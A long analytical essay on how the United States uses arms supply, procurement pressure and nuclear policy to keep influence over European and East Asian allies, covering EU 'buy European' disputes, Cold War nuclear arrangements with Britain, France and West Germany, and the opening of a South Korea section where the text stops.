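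A supplier that withholds spare parts weakens an air force gradually, because the air force can use its stocks for a while and then strip some aircraft to keep others flying. Withholding software updates can have an effect sooner. A modern fighter such as the F-35 recognises a hostile radar by comparing its signal with a library of known signals, which goes out of date as the enemy changes its equipment. European owners rely heavily on the United States to keep the library current. Some Europeans suspect that the F-35 has a hidden "kill switch". No public evidence supports this, but a supplier has little need for one if it can withhold updates and parts.

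A supplier's most lasting hold over a buyer comes from controlling the weapon's design. A buyer without the right to alter a weapon, or the technical data to do it, may be unable to fit its own missile or replace a foreign component. An advanced imported weapon is therefore often an integrated capability, in the sense used earlier, even when the buyer has sole command of it. Simple weapons tie the buyer to the supplier much less; an army with American rifles, for example, can find ammunition elsewhere.

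In March 2025, days after President Trump quarrelled with President Zelensky at the White House, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing. Ukraine kept the weapons it already had but lost some of the information it used for warning and targeting. The United States lifted both suspensions on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

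Ukraine has no defence pact with the United States and had received much of its equipment as aid, so the episode is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a paying NATO ally. But it shows that a supplier can use its position to change a dependent's policy in about a week.

### How much Europe buys from the United States

The United States supplied 58 per cent of the major arms that NATO's European members imported between 2021 and 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) fact sheet *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). Defense News (2026) notes that the share was 64 per cent in SIPRI's previous report, for 2020 to 2024, and that buyers had turned more to South Korea, France and Israel.

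These countries imported no fewer American weapons, even though the American share of their imports fell. Their total imports were 143 per cent higher than in 2016–20, and American arms exports to Europe as a whole more than trebled, although a quarter of those exports were military aid to Ukraine. Individual countries also differed widely from the average, as SIPRI's figures for 2021–25 show.

| Importer | American share of arms imports | Largest other supplier |
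|---|---|---|
| Italy | 93% | France, 2.6% |
| Norway | 93% | Denmark, 1.8% |
| Netherlands | 89% | Romania, 4.8% |
| United Kingdom | 85% | Israel, 8.2% |
| Spain | 49% | Switzerland, 25% |
| Poland | 44% | South Korea, 47% |
| Germany | 37% | Israel, 55% |
| Greece | 17% | France, 68% |

The table's figures are shares of imports, so they leave out what a country buys from its own factories. Italy and Britain have large arms industries, so they depend on the United States less than the table suggests. Kubilius, counting all purchases, said Europeans buy about 35 per cent of their equipment from the United States.

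Existing orders will keep Europe tied to American arms for decades. At the end of 2025, twelve European states had ordered or preselected 466 F-35s, 39 of them during that year, when European leaders were already talking about relying less on the United States.

### From the Defence Fund to SAFE

In May 2019 an under-secretary from the Pentagon and another from the State Department wrote to the EU's foreign policy chief about the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development of weapons. They objected to draft conditions that would largely exclude companies controlled from outside the EU, and hinted that the United States might impose similar restrictions in return. They also warned of duplication, as Albright had in 1998. Few immediate sales were at stake, because the fund does not buy weapons in quantity, but its rules aimed to keep the resulting designs free from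 outside control.

Much more money came with Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a programme created in 2025 under which the EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to member states for defence. According to Portfolio's *Új fordulat jön a Magyarországot is érintő uniós fegyverkezésnél* (2026), generally no more than 35 per cent of the cost of a product's components may come from outside the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Ukraine. An air defence system with €100 million of components could therefore include up to €35 million of American ones, but a complete American system would not qualify.

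The ceiling applies only to the borrowed money, so a government can still buy F-35s from its own budget. SAFE loans also don't always create new orders for European factories. Hungary's revised plan, which EU governments approved on 19 November 2026, is worth €5.4 billion. According to a list of projects in the Hungarian press, €3.45 billion of that would finance contracts already signed, and about €602 million would go to two stretches of motorway.

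The EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027 has a similar preference. Investor.bg's *САЩ искат Европа да поеме сама своята защита*, citing Politico, says that Kyiv can buy elsewhere with special permission from Brussels if the need is urgent or Europe cannot supply what Ukraine needs, as with missiles for the American Patriot air defence system.

Washington had more to lose from the EU's plan to revise its 2009 defence procurement directive, because the directive governs what member states buy with their own money. In a 2025 white paper, the EU promised that the revision would consider a European preference. European Security & Defence (2025) points out that the white paper also described defence investment as helping European manufacturing. European governments, too, had commercial reasons for their position.

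### The American warnings of 2026

The State Department and the Pentagon sent their objections to the European Commission in February 2026, during a public consultation on the directive (Magenta 2026, *US rejects ‘Buy European’ in defence procurement, vows retaliation*). They said the United States "fully supports European rearmament", but opposed any change that would limit American companies' part in national defence purchases. They argued that a European preference would slow rearmament, make NATO forces less able to operate together, and break a promise in the 2025 EU–US trade deal to "substantially increase procurement" of American military equipment.

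They backed this up with a specific threat. Buy American laws require the Pentagon to favour domestic products, but 19 EU states have reciprocal agreements with Washington, and waivers linked to these let their companies compete for some American contracts. If the EU adopted a preference for national purchases, the United States would probably review all of the waivers. It would then grant exceptions case by case, and only where NATO needed compatible or standard equipment, according to a *Politico* report cited by Real.gr.

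Carrying out the threat would hurt some Europeans far more than others. Kubilius says that Americans buy only about 1 per cent of their equipment from European industry, so European manufacturers as a whole would lose little. But according to SIPRI, a fifth of Dutch arms exports in 2021–25 went to the United States, and companies such as Sweden's Saab and Italy's Leonardo have built up business there. A government with such a company at home has reason to argue for a weak preference, whatever it thinks about depending on the United States.

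Days before the submission became public, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in Bratislava that Washington wanted strong partners and was not asking Europe to be a vassal. El País' *Trump amenaza a la UE con represalias por la regulación* (2026) reports that the French foreign ministry replied on social media by contrasting strong partners with "well funded customers".

In September Washington again threatened retaliation, this time over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. It complained that a proposed competitiveness fund would "impede" partnership because it favoured European products, according to Euronews' *US threatens EU with retaliation over European preference in EU budget* (2026). On 30 September Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, attacked the preference in a speech in Brussels, saying it could destabilise the transatlantic arms industry and benefit Europe's enemies,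 as Euronews' *Πρέσβης ΗΠΑ στην ΕΕ* (2026) reported.

Puzder objected to limits on foreign components and to the requirement that control of a weapon's design stay inside the EU. He also asked the EU to extend the exceptions in the Ukraine loan to its future defence funds. Kubilius answered that the Americans themselves expected Europe to take primary responsibility for its defence, which would require its own technologies and industry.

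### A directive that keeps slipping

The EU has since made limited changes to its procurement rules. A directive published on 3 November 2026 raised the threshold above which EU rules cover supply and service contracts from €432,000 to €2 million, and made it easier to move military goods between member states. Crowell & Moring's *EU Simplifies Rules On Defense Procurement And Transfers Of Defense-Related Products* (2026) notes that the Commission still has to propose the more comprehensive reform, which would contain any European preference. A separate proposal of 9 September would introduce a preference into civil procurement but exclude contracts that the defence directive covers.

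The Commission originally planned to present the larger reform in the third quarter of 2026. It postponed this to 9 December and is now considering February 2027. ПРАЙМ's *ЕК отложила реформу оборонных закупок ЕС из-за разногласий, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an article in the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, attributes the delay to disputes over European preference and joint buying. One dispute concerned the Commission's wish to limit governments' use of national security as a reason to ignore the common rules. *The ‘Buy European’ ambition collides with defence targets* (Sáenz de Tejada, 2026), Rapporteur's own summary of the article, also describes national governments as divided over what to buy and where.

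On 30 November Kubilius seemed to give Washington much of what it wanted. He said the Commission did not intend to impose strict rules requiring governments to buy European, according to Європейська правда's *Кубілюс* (2026). One idea was to let each state decide how far to open its market. He added that it was too early to predict the final text. Even a firm preference would take time to have any effect; the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the larger reform to apply only from 2029 or 2030.

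It is hard to say how much American pressure contributed to this retreat. Washington had lobbied against strict rules for months, but European governments' own disagreements were enough to explain the delay. Fear of American trade measures may have influenced some governments. Bonini (2025), in *Many European procurement contracts given to third-country suppliers*, reported that European arms makers were complaining about reluctance in the EU institutions to favour European suppliers, which stemmed from some officials' hope of avoiding American tariffs.

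### Could Europe supply itself?

One argument for European preference is that governments that expect to fight without American help cannot safely rely on weapons that need American parts, software and consent. Another is that joint orders for fewer models would reduce duplication among European arms makers and lower the price of each weapon. The European Parliament supports a single defence market on those grounds (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). European officials also describe their plan as an answer to Buy American, since the United States already favours its own manufacturers (Euronews, 2026).

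The usual reply is that Europe cannot yet make enough weapons. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said a few hours after Puzder's speech that the allies did not have "the luxury" of debating where their weapons came from. He said that the money was available but European factories were not producing enough. Member states' defence spending grew by about 79 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to the European Court of Auditors (2026), which helps to explain why buyers who needed weapons quickly looked abroad. But Rutte said that American industry was not producing enough either, so ordering from American companies does not guarantee quick delivery.

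European industry is also larger than its sales within Europe suggest. EU members' combined arms exports in 2021–25 were two thirds as large as America's, and only 16 per cent of them went to other EU states. Almost 80 per cent of French exports left Europe. Some of the exports outside the EU were aid to Ukraine, and factories that make frigates for Indonesia cannot quickly switch to air defence missiles. Still, Europe's shortage is partly due to a lack of orders and coordination. Manufacturers will not build new production lines without long contracts, which governments will not sign when a foreign supplier can deliver sooner.

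A preference with exceptions for urgent needs, as in the Ukraine loan, is a reasonable answer to this problem. But almost any purchase looks urgent to a government that fears Russia, and an aircraft bought as a stopgap may stay in service for forty years. Exceptions would work better for missiles, which an army uses up, than for aircraft.

Buying European would also leave each country dependent on other Europeans. Wilson, a British commentator, complains in *EU defence* (*City A.M.*) that "buy European" really means "buy French". A manufacturer still needs its own government's authorisation to send military goods to another EU country. An individual licence takes six or seven weeks even in simple cases, according to National Law Review's *EU Defence Transfers and Procurement*, and the November directive left national licence conditions largely intact. A French or German government could therefore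 also refuse a neighbour military goods it needed. The risk may be smaller than with American suppliers, because several European suppliers depend on one another, whereas Europe depends on the United States much more than the United States depends on Europe.

### Sales, compatibility, speed or influence

The wish to protect arms sales is the best-supported explanation for the American objections. Europe took 38 per cent of American arms exports in 2021–25, making it the largest regional buyer for the first time in two decades. When Washington wanted to deter the EU from favouring European arms, it threatened to close a market and cited a trade deal, but did not threaten to withdraw troops or weaken its promise to defend Europe.

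American officials also cite interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to use each other's ammunition, data and supplies. This is a real military concern, but common technical standards can meet it wherever a weapon comes from. On these grounds, the United States should object as much to Poland's South Korean weapons as to French ones. The February submission itself suggests a narrower remedy. If Washington can protect compatibility through case-by-case exceptions to Buy American, the EU could do the same with exceptions to its own preference.

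The need for fast supply would justify exceptions where European factories cannot deliver in time, but not the submission's opposition to any limit on American companies. Puzder's request to extend the Ukraine loan's exceptions is closer to an argument about speed. If a directive included such exceptions, Washington's response would show how much speed matters to it.

Influence is harder to separate from sales as a motive because American weapons bring both. The administration has encouraged European military spending while resisting the preference for European arms. That is roughly what it would do if it wanted larger European forces but also a say in how they acted, or if it only wanted export orders. Puzder's complaint about design control seems to be about influence, but it could also be commercial, since the company that owns a design earns money from upgrades and has trade secrets to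 protect.

A "made in NATO" rule would treat components from any NATO country as domestic. It would let American, British, Canadian and Turkish companies compete on equal terms but exclude South Korea and Israel, the largest suppliers to Poland and Germany. The rule would protect American sales, but it would not settle the question because the United States would keep its influence through components that counted as domestic but could still need Washington's consent for re-export.

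An offer that protected American sales but ended American control over the weapons would be a better test of Washington's motives. European governments could agree to keep buying from American companies, and to pay a fair price for the designs, if they could alter, maintain and transfer the weapons without American permission. If Washington accepted, one could reasonably conclude that it mainly wanted the sales. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Washington might fear losing technology to competitors or enemies. But if it also refused advance consent for transfers between NATO allies, where that fear is weakest, a desire for influence would become the more likely explanation.

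## American pressure on the nuclear forces of Britain, France and West Germany

An ally that can fire nuclear missiles on its own might start a war that American forces would have to finish. That is a more serious risk for Washington than losing a sale, and perhaps some influence, when an ally buys a European missile instead of an American one. In the early 1960s the United States tried to bring all of NATO's nuclear weapons under one command. Britain kept a national force but came to depend on American missiles, France built its own force and left NATO's military command, and West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons.

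### One centre of control

Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, argued for a single command in a June 1962 speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, known as *The No-Cities Doctrine* (McNamara, 1962). He said that if the Soviet Union made a major attack on NATO, the United States would aim at Soviet military forces and hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet society later. Soviet leaders would then have a strong reason to spare Western cities, because they would still have their own to lose.

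An ally could ruin this plan with a few missiles. A small nuclear force is useful mainly against cities, which are large and cannot move. If an ally destroyed Moscow in the first hour, Soviet leaders would have much less to gain from restraint. McNamara therefore called the set of targets in a general nuclear war "indivisible" and asked for "unity of planning, concentration of executive authority, and central direction".

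He thought small national nuclear forces were bad for their owners too. Using one against a great power's cities would be suicide, and using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. If the Soviet Union thought an ally was likely to fire independently, it would be tempted to destroy the ally's weapons first. Such forces were also expensive, soon went out of date, and encouraged other countries to build their own.

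A nuclear force can be both too weak to deter anyone and too dangerous to allow, as an invented example shows. Suppose Soviet leaders are thinking of seizing part of West Germany. They put the chance of an American nuclear reply at 50 per cent and, independently of that, the chance of a French one at 40 per cent. The French force raises the chance of at least one nuclear reply from 50 to 70 per cent, so it makes an attack riskier. But the extra 20 points all come from cases in which France uses nuclear weapons although the United States has decided not to.

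Those 20 points give a European government additional protection, but to Washington they are the added chance of a nuclear war that it chose not to fight and could hardly stay out of, since the Soviet Union might not know or care whose missile had hit it. The second force reduces the overall risk of nuclear war only if it makes a Soviet attack at least 29 per cent less likely. McNamara believed that small forces deterred very little, and on that assumption they increased the overall risk. French strategists believed that a second centre of decision deterred a good deal, because an attacker would have to predict the actions of two governments instead of one.

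The allies also had reason to doubt that Washington would decide well on their behalf. Soviet missiles could by then reach American cities, and an American president might hesitate to risk those cities to defend Hamburg. The central plan was also less orderly than the speech implied. In 1965 McNamara told the West German defence minister that "there exists no rational plan for the use of nuclear weapons located in Europe", according to *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018), a study of how alliances affect the spread of nuclear weapons.

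McNamara did offer the allies a larger part in making nuclear policy, and he committed five American missile submarines to NATO. In the same speech he asked them to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. Some West Germans disliked this arrangement, in which Americans would control the nuclear weapons and Europeans would provide conventional forces. According to the introduction to a reprint, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (McNamara, 1962), the speech caused a furore and he soon played down the idea of sparing cities. He maintained his objection to separate nuclear forces for longer.

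### Britain's bargain

Britain already had a nuclear force when McNamara spoke. It had been America's main partner in building the first atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress restricted foreign access to American nuclear information. Britain then built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. By 1960 its bombers were becoming too vulnerable to Soviet air defences. The government gave up its own long-range missile and arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch from a safer distance.

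In late 1962 the United States cancelled the Skybolt missile for its own bombers as well as Britain's. Skybolt was expensive and had failed in tests, which were sufficient reasons to cancel it. But the decision came only months after the Ann Arbor speech, and to many in Britain it looked like an attempt to end the British force by depriving it of a missile. The episode is better evidence of how vulnerable Britain had become to American decisions than of an American plan to disarm it.

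Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met at Nassau in the Bahamas that December. Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles, and Britain would build the submarines and warheads. In return, Britain would assign the force to NATO, except where its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

By accepting the exception, Washington gave up the single centre of decision McNamara had argued for. A prime minister could withdraw the submarines and fire their missiles alone, and an attack that made Britain consider nuclear war would almost certainly involve its supreme national interests. The arrangement still made the force much more acceptable to Washington in peacetime, because British planners would work out targets with NATO and Britain would need American help to keep its missiles working. Like a supplier of spare parts, the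 United States could weaken the force over time by withholding that help, but it could not stop a launch.

Macmillan needed the exception because, as Lanoszka writes, he had to preserve "at minimum the fiction of an independent nuclear deterrent," which was important to British voters. "Fiction" seems too strong for a force that a prime minister could order to fire, but it fairly describes how the force was supplied. Britain and France both acquired nuclear weapons, but only France can maintain them without American technology.

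The British resented the way the Americans had treated them in the affair, and for some time after Nassau they were unsure exactly what they had agreed to. This helped turn them against the next American proposal, a jointly manned nuclear fleet.

### France's refusal

Kennedy offered France Polaris on similar terms. President Charles de Gaulle turned the offer down in January 1963, when he also announced that he would keep Britain out of the European Economic Community. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 but had neither a missile submarine nor a warhead suited to Polaris, so the offer was worth less to it than to Britain. De Gaulle also objected on principle to a French weapon that depended on American supply.

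He had a recent example in the Suez Crisis of 1956, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt. *Nuclear Orphans*, an American Affairs essay on European nuclear options, traces the French bomb to Suez and to France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam two years earlier, after which French leaders wanted to stop depending on other countries' decisions. A firmer American promise to defend France against the Soviet Union would have done little to address that grievance.

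American officials opposed the French nuclear force partly because they thought it made a West German one more likely. Lanoszka reports that Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, gave the president this reason in a memorandum. If Britain and France both had the bomb, a West German chancellor would find it harder to explain to voters why their country could not have it too. An official with this worry could oppose an ally's weapon even if he trusted that ally never to misuse it.

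France lost less security by withdrawing from NATO's integrated command in 1966 than most allies would have. It remained a party to the treaty, and West Germany, with several hundred thousand American troops, still lay between France and the Soviet army. De Gaulle's nuclear force made withdrawal safer, though his views about American power predated the force.

The United States later helped the French force it had failed to prevent. From the early 1970s, under President Nixon, American specialists secretly advised French weapons designers. American law limited what they could reveal, so they sometimes listened to a French plan and indicated whether it would work, a method known as negative guidance. Richard Ullman, an American political scientist, made the help public in 1989. NATO's members had declared in 1974 that the British and French forces contributed to the alliance's deterrence.

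American Affairs attributes a general "nuclear pragmatism" to Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who did not think stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was worth sacrificing their other aims. That fits the French case, because by 1970 Washington could no longer prevent a French nuclear force by refusing to help, though refusing could make the force less safe and more expensive. Helping gave Washington some knowledge of the force and a favour it could withdraw.

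| | Britain | France | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in early 1962 | Nuclear force in service | Bomb tested, force being built | No bomb, and a promise not to make one at home |
| Main American offer | Polaris missiles | Polaris missiles | A share in a joint fleet |
| Response | Accepted, with an exception for national emergencies | Refused | Accepted, but the plan collapsed |
| Who could order a launch in 1970 | British prime minister | French president | No German leader |

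Of the three countries, only Britain and France kept national nuclear forces, and both already had the bomb. Washington could make a small force harder to maintain, but neither country was likely to give up a weapon its leaders had committed so much to. West Germany had no bomb, so Washington still had time to stop it from building one.

### West Germany's unfinished promise

In 1954, as the Western allies prepared to end their occupation, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its territory. The promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere, and Adenauer later hinted to Kennedy that it might not last. He cited a legal doctrine under which an agreement binds only while circumstances remain essentially the same.

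Nuclear weapons protected West Germans but also frightened them. In 1955 a NATO exercise simulated a nuclear war on the alliance's own territory that would have caused more than five million West German casualties. The Eisenhower administration planned to rely on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than soldiers, but Adenauer regarded the American soldiers in West Germany as the best sign that the United States would fight for it.

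In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Radford, wanted to cut the American army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Secretary of State Dulles that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". Adenauer promoted his minister of atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, to defence minister, and West Germany then joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons. Eisenhower made no such cut in Europe. Lanoszka concludes from this that allies judge a nuclear promise largely by the conventional troops behind it, and start to consider getting their own bomb when they expect those troops to leave.

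Few allies have ever had stronger protection than West Germany. Besides a treaty and American divisions, it had American nuclear weapons on its soil, and its troops had physical access to some of them under a NATO scheme. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites this as a difficulty for the view that reassurance is enough to stop an ally from wanting the bomb.

In November 1961, Kennedy asked Adenauer whether he still stood by West Germany's promise of 1954. Kennedy also told the British that the United States would consider "hauling out" of Europe if West Germany broke the promise, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. In February 1963, he was still expressing doubts about the promise in a memorandum to two senior officials, *President Kennedy to Honorable William Tyler and Honorable Paul Nitze* (Kennedy, 1963).

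President Johnson also worried about the generations after Adenauer's. In December 1964 he warned the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that some 17-year-old in Germany might be a "little Hitler" in three years' time if they did not solve the problem. Some State Department officials were less worried. In a 1966 report, they listed West Germany as a possible nuclear power but thought it had little reason to become one.

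These fears were partly about entrapment, meaning being drawn into an ally's war, and partly about Germany itself. The United States worked much harder to prevent a German bomb than it did against the French one, because of the Nazi past and because the Soviet Union might have gone to war over a German bomb. If entrapment had been the only concern, the French bomb should have been more alarming, since it already existed.

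### A fleet that nobody could take home

The multilateral force (MLF) was an American plan to give West Germany a share in nuclear weapons but no power to use them alone. Several allies would pay for a fleet of surface ships armed with Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew of mixed nationality, so that no government could claim it as its own, and the United States would keep a veto over firing. According to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*, Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that one purpose of the force was to make it harder for the Germans to press for weapons of their own.

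The fleet would have been an almost perfect integrated capability, but Kennedy suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they "realized how little they were getting for their money".

The Germans were the fleet's most loyal supporters, and eventually almost its only ones. They saw it as a way of tying American nuclear weapons to Europe, and feared that if they turned it down, other countries would suspect them of wanting a bomb of their own. The British disliked putting their weapons in a mixed force when they had just secured the right to use them alone. De Gaulle first thought the plan a good way to stop the Germans from building a bomb, but later attacked it as an American challenge to French leadership in Europe. Greece and Turkey lost enthusiasm, and Canada withdrew its support.

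The Soviet Union and its allies campaigned against the fleet too. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, feared that it would give West Germany more influence over American policy and make NATO more aggressive. Moscow came to insist that it would not sign a nonproliferation treaty that allowed such arrangements. Washington therefore could not have both the fleet and the treaty, and around the end of 1964 it quietly dropped the fleet. In 1966 McNamara promoted a replacement, the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee that made no decisions but let allies without nuclear weapons learn about American plans and discuss them.

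The MLF is good evidence that Washington did not object to Germans handling nuclear weapons, so long as they could not fire them alone. It is weaker evidence of Washington's motives, because an American veto would have removed the risk of entrapment, preserved American influence and prevented a German national force. An official with any of these aims could have supported the plan.

### Did threats keep the bomb from Bonn?

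In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. West Germany signed it on 28 November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection was not enough to make West Germany join, and that Washington also had to threaten to withdraw that protection.

In Gerzhoy's theory, an ally facing a dangerous enemy will want both a guarantor and its own nuclear weapons, because it can never be certain that the guarantor will defend it. Promising more support does not remove this doubt, since the guarantor may change its mind later. To stop the ally, the guarantor must threaten to end its protection if the nuclear programme continues and promise to keep protecting the ally if the programme stops. The threat works best on an ally that cannot defend itself alone. According to Miller,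 Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 American dependents as having explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite American protection.

Lanoszka finds this puzzling because an ally that wants the bomb for fear of abandonment should want it more when threatened with abandonment. Such threats can still work, probably because an ally cannot replace its protector quickly. A country that starts a nuclear programme may need years to produce a force that could survive an attack, and during those years it would have neither the bomb nor the guarantor. Continuing the programme is therefore dangerous if the guarantor would leave because of it. But an ally that expects troops to withdraw whatever it does has more reason to continue, since giving up the programme would not bring them back.

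Gerzhoy's best-known piece of evidence is a conversation in February 1968 between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, a party leader sent by Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. According to the American record, Rostow said that if West Germany refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its own weapons, the country would "tear apart the Alliance" and face a very difficult period in which it might be destroyed. He was describing the danger a state faces between starting a nuclear programme and having a usable force. Gerzhoy concludes that Bonn then came under "unsustainable pressure" to sign.

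Lanoszka disputes almost every step linking Rostow's warning to West Germany's signing of the treaty. Barzel's written summary of the talk for Kiesinger apparently left out the threat. Kiesinger never signed the treaty. West German leaders had already decided against a national bomb, so Rostow was threatening to punish something they did not intend to do. Lanoszka also cites other research describing the Johnson administration as choosing "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over a ruthless approach.

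He argues that West German politics decided the matter. Kiesinger governed in a coalition whose conservative members hated the treaty. Strauss, by then finance minister, threatened to resign over it, and critics compared the treaty to Versailles. After the 1969 election, Willy Brandt became chancellor in a government without the conservatives. His policy of Ostpolitik sought better relations with the Soviet bloc, which regarded West Germany's signature as one test of his sincerity. He signed within weeks, while the Nixon administration mostly stood aside. One American document attributed the progress to an "absence of pressure".

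| Episode | Gerzhoy's reading | Lanoszka's reading |
|---|---|---|
| West German interest in the bomb from the 1950s | An insecure ally never fully trusts its guarantor | Expected troop cuts turned ordinary doubt into serious fear |
| Kiesinger's softer line on the treaty in 1967 | The result of heavy American pressure | His earlier hostility may have been a bargaining tactic |
| Rostow's warning in 1968 | A decisive threat of abandonment | A threat that may not have reached Kiesinger, over a bomb Bonn had already ruled out |
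| The signature in 1969 | Coercion combined with assurance | Brandt's election and his policy towards the East |

A dispute over money also suggests that American threats had limits. Stationing troops in West Germany cost the United States $749 million in foreign exchange in 1962, more than twice the 1956 figure, and the United States wanted West Germany to offset this by buying American weapons. McNamara told the Germans that the United States could not accept the loss of gold unless they paid, but insisted that he was not threatening them. At one point in the first year of the 1964 agreement, the Germans had paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion they had promised. Lanoszka reasons that the United States could not easily use its troops as leverage when it also needed them to deter the Soviet Union.

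The comparison with the bomb is imperfect, because an American threat to withdraw that failed over payments could still have deterred a West German nuclear programme. West Germany could delay a payment without much danger, since nobody in Washington would abandon Central Europe over a late arms order. A nuclear programme would have frightened France and Britain as well as Moscow, and an American president might have found it easier to withdraw with French and British support.

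Lanoszka is more convincing on the signature itself, since Brandt's decision came long after Rostow's warning and the government had changed in between. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* supports him on another point, reporting that West German national production of nuclear weapons was not at issue, whether or not Bonn signed. The dispute in those years was over a treaty that would close the option permanently. An American background paper, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (April 1967), attributed German reluctance to the prospect of giving up access to nuclear weapons "for all time" without progress towards reunification.

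Gerzhoy has a stronger case about the alliance as a whole. Protection plainly did not remove West German interest in the bomb, and German leaders knew how much they had to lose. Egon Bahr, Brandt's adviser, wrote in 1968 that straining relations with the United States, "our protector", would be especially serious. Kiesinger said the following year that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". Lanoszka quotes both men and accepts that the fear of isolation limited Bonn's choices, but he does not count it as coercion, because no specific American threat produced it. That distinction cannot have mattered much to West Germany, since a dependent that already knows what its guarantor would do may give way without being threatened.

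West Germany also won concessions for signing. The treaty would run for 25 years rather than indefinitely, and European inspectors could apply its controls, which eased German worries about Soviet industrial espionage. West Germany also kept a large civilian nuclear industry that could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It therefore retained much of the knowledge needed to make the weapons it had renounced, which may explain why the agreement held under later governments that trusted Washington less.

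Miller, who admires Gerzhoy's article, asks how much reassurance a guarantor must add to its threats. The United States had given West Germany troops, weapons and a treaty, yet the loss of the MLF seems to have revived West German interest in the bomb. Miller also asks why allies start nuclear programmes at all if they can foresee the pressure. He suggests that the United States gained a reputation for punishing such programmes only in the 1970s, when it acted against South Korea and Taiwan.

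### European nuclear options since 2025

In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron opened a debate about whether France's nuclear weapons should protect other European countries. Friedrich Merz, shortly before he became German chancellor, had said he wanted to discuss nuclear protection with France and Britain. In July the two countries declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent. None of these steps would give Germany its own nuclear weapons, which it renounced again in the 1990 treaty that allowed it to reunify.

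The American demand that Europe defend itself has mostly not extended to nuclear weapons, since Hegseth asked the allies to take over only conventional security. This is roughly the arrangement McNamara wanted, in which Europeans provide more of the conventional forces and an American president controls most of the alliance's nuclear weapons. According to American Affairs, the United States does not currently support the spread of nuclear weapons among its allies, but it changed its policy towards Pakistan once it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

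Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, makes the usual American case for keeping the nuclear promise strong. In *Arms Control* (Payne, 2024), he argues that allies such as Germany do without their own nuclear weapons because they trust extended deterrence, the threat by one state to retaliate for an attack on another. He expects several of them to seek the bomb if they lose that trust. Payne wants the United States to rebuild its shorter-range nuclear forces, so his warning supports a policy he favours anyway. Gerzhoy would doubt that even a strong promise is enough. West Germany's record partly supports Payne, since its interest in nuclear weapons rose when American protection looked less certain, but that interest never quite disappeared when the protection was strong.

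A wider French role would revive McNamara's objection, even though it would not create a new nuclear state. If France promised to protect Poland or Germany, a French president might have to consider using nuclear weapons in crises that France would otherwise have stayed out of, and the United States could be drawn into a war it had not chosen. A Nassau-style bargain, in which France assigned its weapons to NATO but kept the right to withdraw them, would reduce the danger somewhat, but it looks unlikely because France has never joined even the Nuclear Planning Group. However, an American government that wants to do less in Europe may mind losing control less than Kennedy did.

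New national nuclear forces look less likely than a wider French role. An essay in American Affairs calls European proliferation improbable over the next decade because it would be expensive, older voters carry weight and would rather protect their pensions, and few leaders would take the risk. It finds it more plausible that allies will hint at building weapons to get firmer American promises. It quotes a West German politician of the 1960s who saw more to gain from letting others persuade his country not to build the bomb than from starting work on it. That tactic worked on an American government that was determined to stay in Europe and afraid of a German bomb, but it would be much riskier with a guarantor looking for a reason to leave.

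## American limits on South Korean and Taiwanese weapons and command

South Korea was one of the least independent countries under a guarantor's protection. When the Korean War stopped in 1953, the country was poor and in ruins, and a stronger enemy remained about 50 kilometres from its capital. The United States signed a defence pact, kept more than 50,000 troops there through the 1960s, stationed nuclear weapons alongside them, and commanded the South Korean army as well as its own. Yet in the early 1970s South Korea began work on a nuclear bomb. The United States had made large troop cuts there, of the kind that Adenauer had feared in West Germany but that never happened.

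### A division goes home

In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to kill President Park Chung-hee at his residence, the Blue House. Days later North Korea captured the American ship *Pueblo* and its crew. Park wanted the United States to promise automatic retaliation for another such raid. According to Lanoszka, President Johnson's envoy, Cyrus Vance, refused and described Park to Johnson as volatile and frustrated. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in 1969, President Nixon also decided against a military response.

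About 50,000 South Korean soldiers were fighting in Vietnam, and Park came away from a meeting with Nixon in August 1969 believing that American troops would stay in Korea for as long as his own stayed in Vietnam. In March 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American infantry divisions, about 20,000 men, by the middle of 1971. Park called the announcement a "profound shock". That August Vice President Spiro Agnew declared at a press conference in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years.

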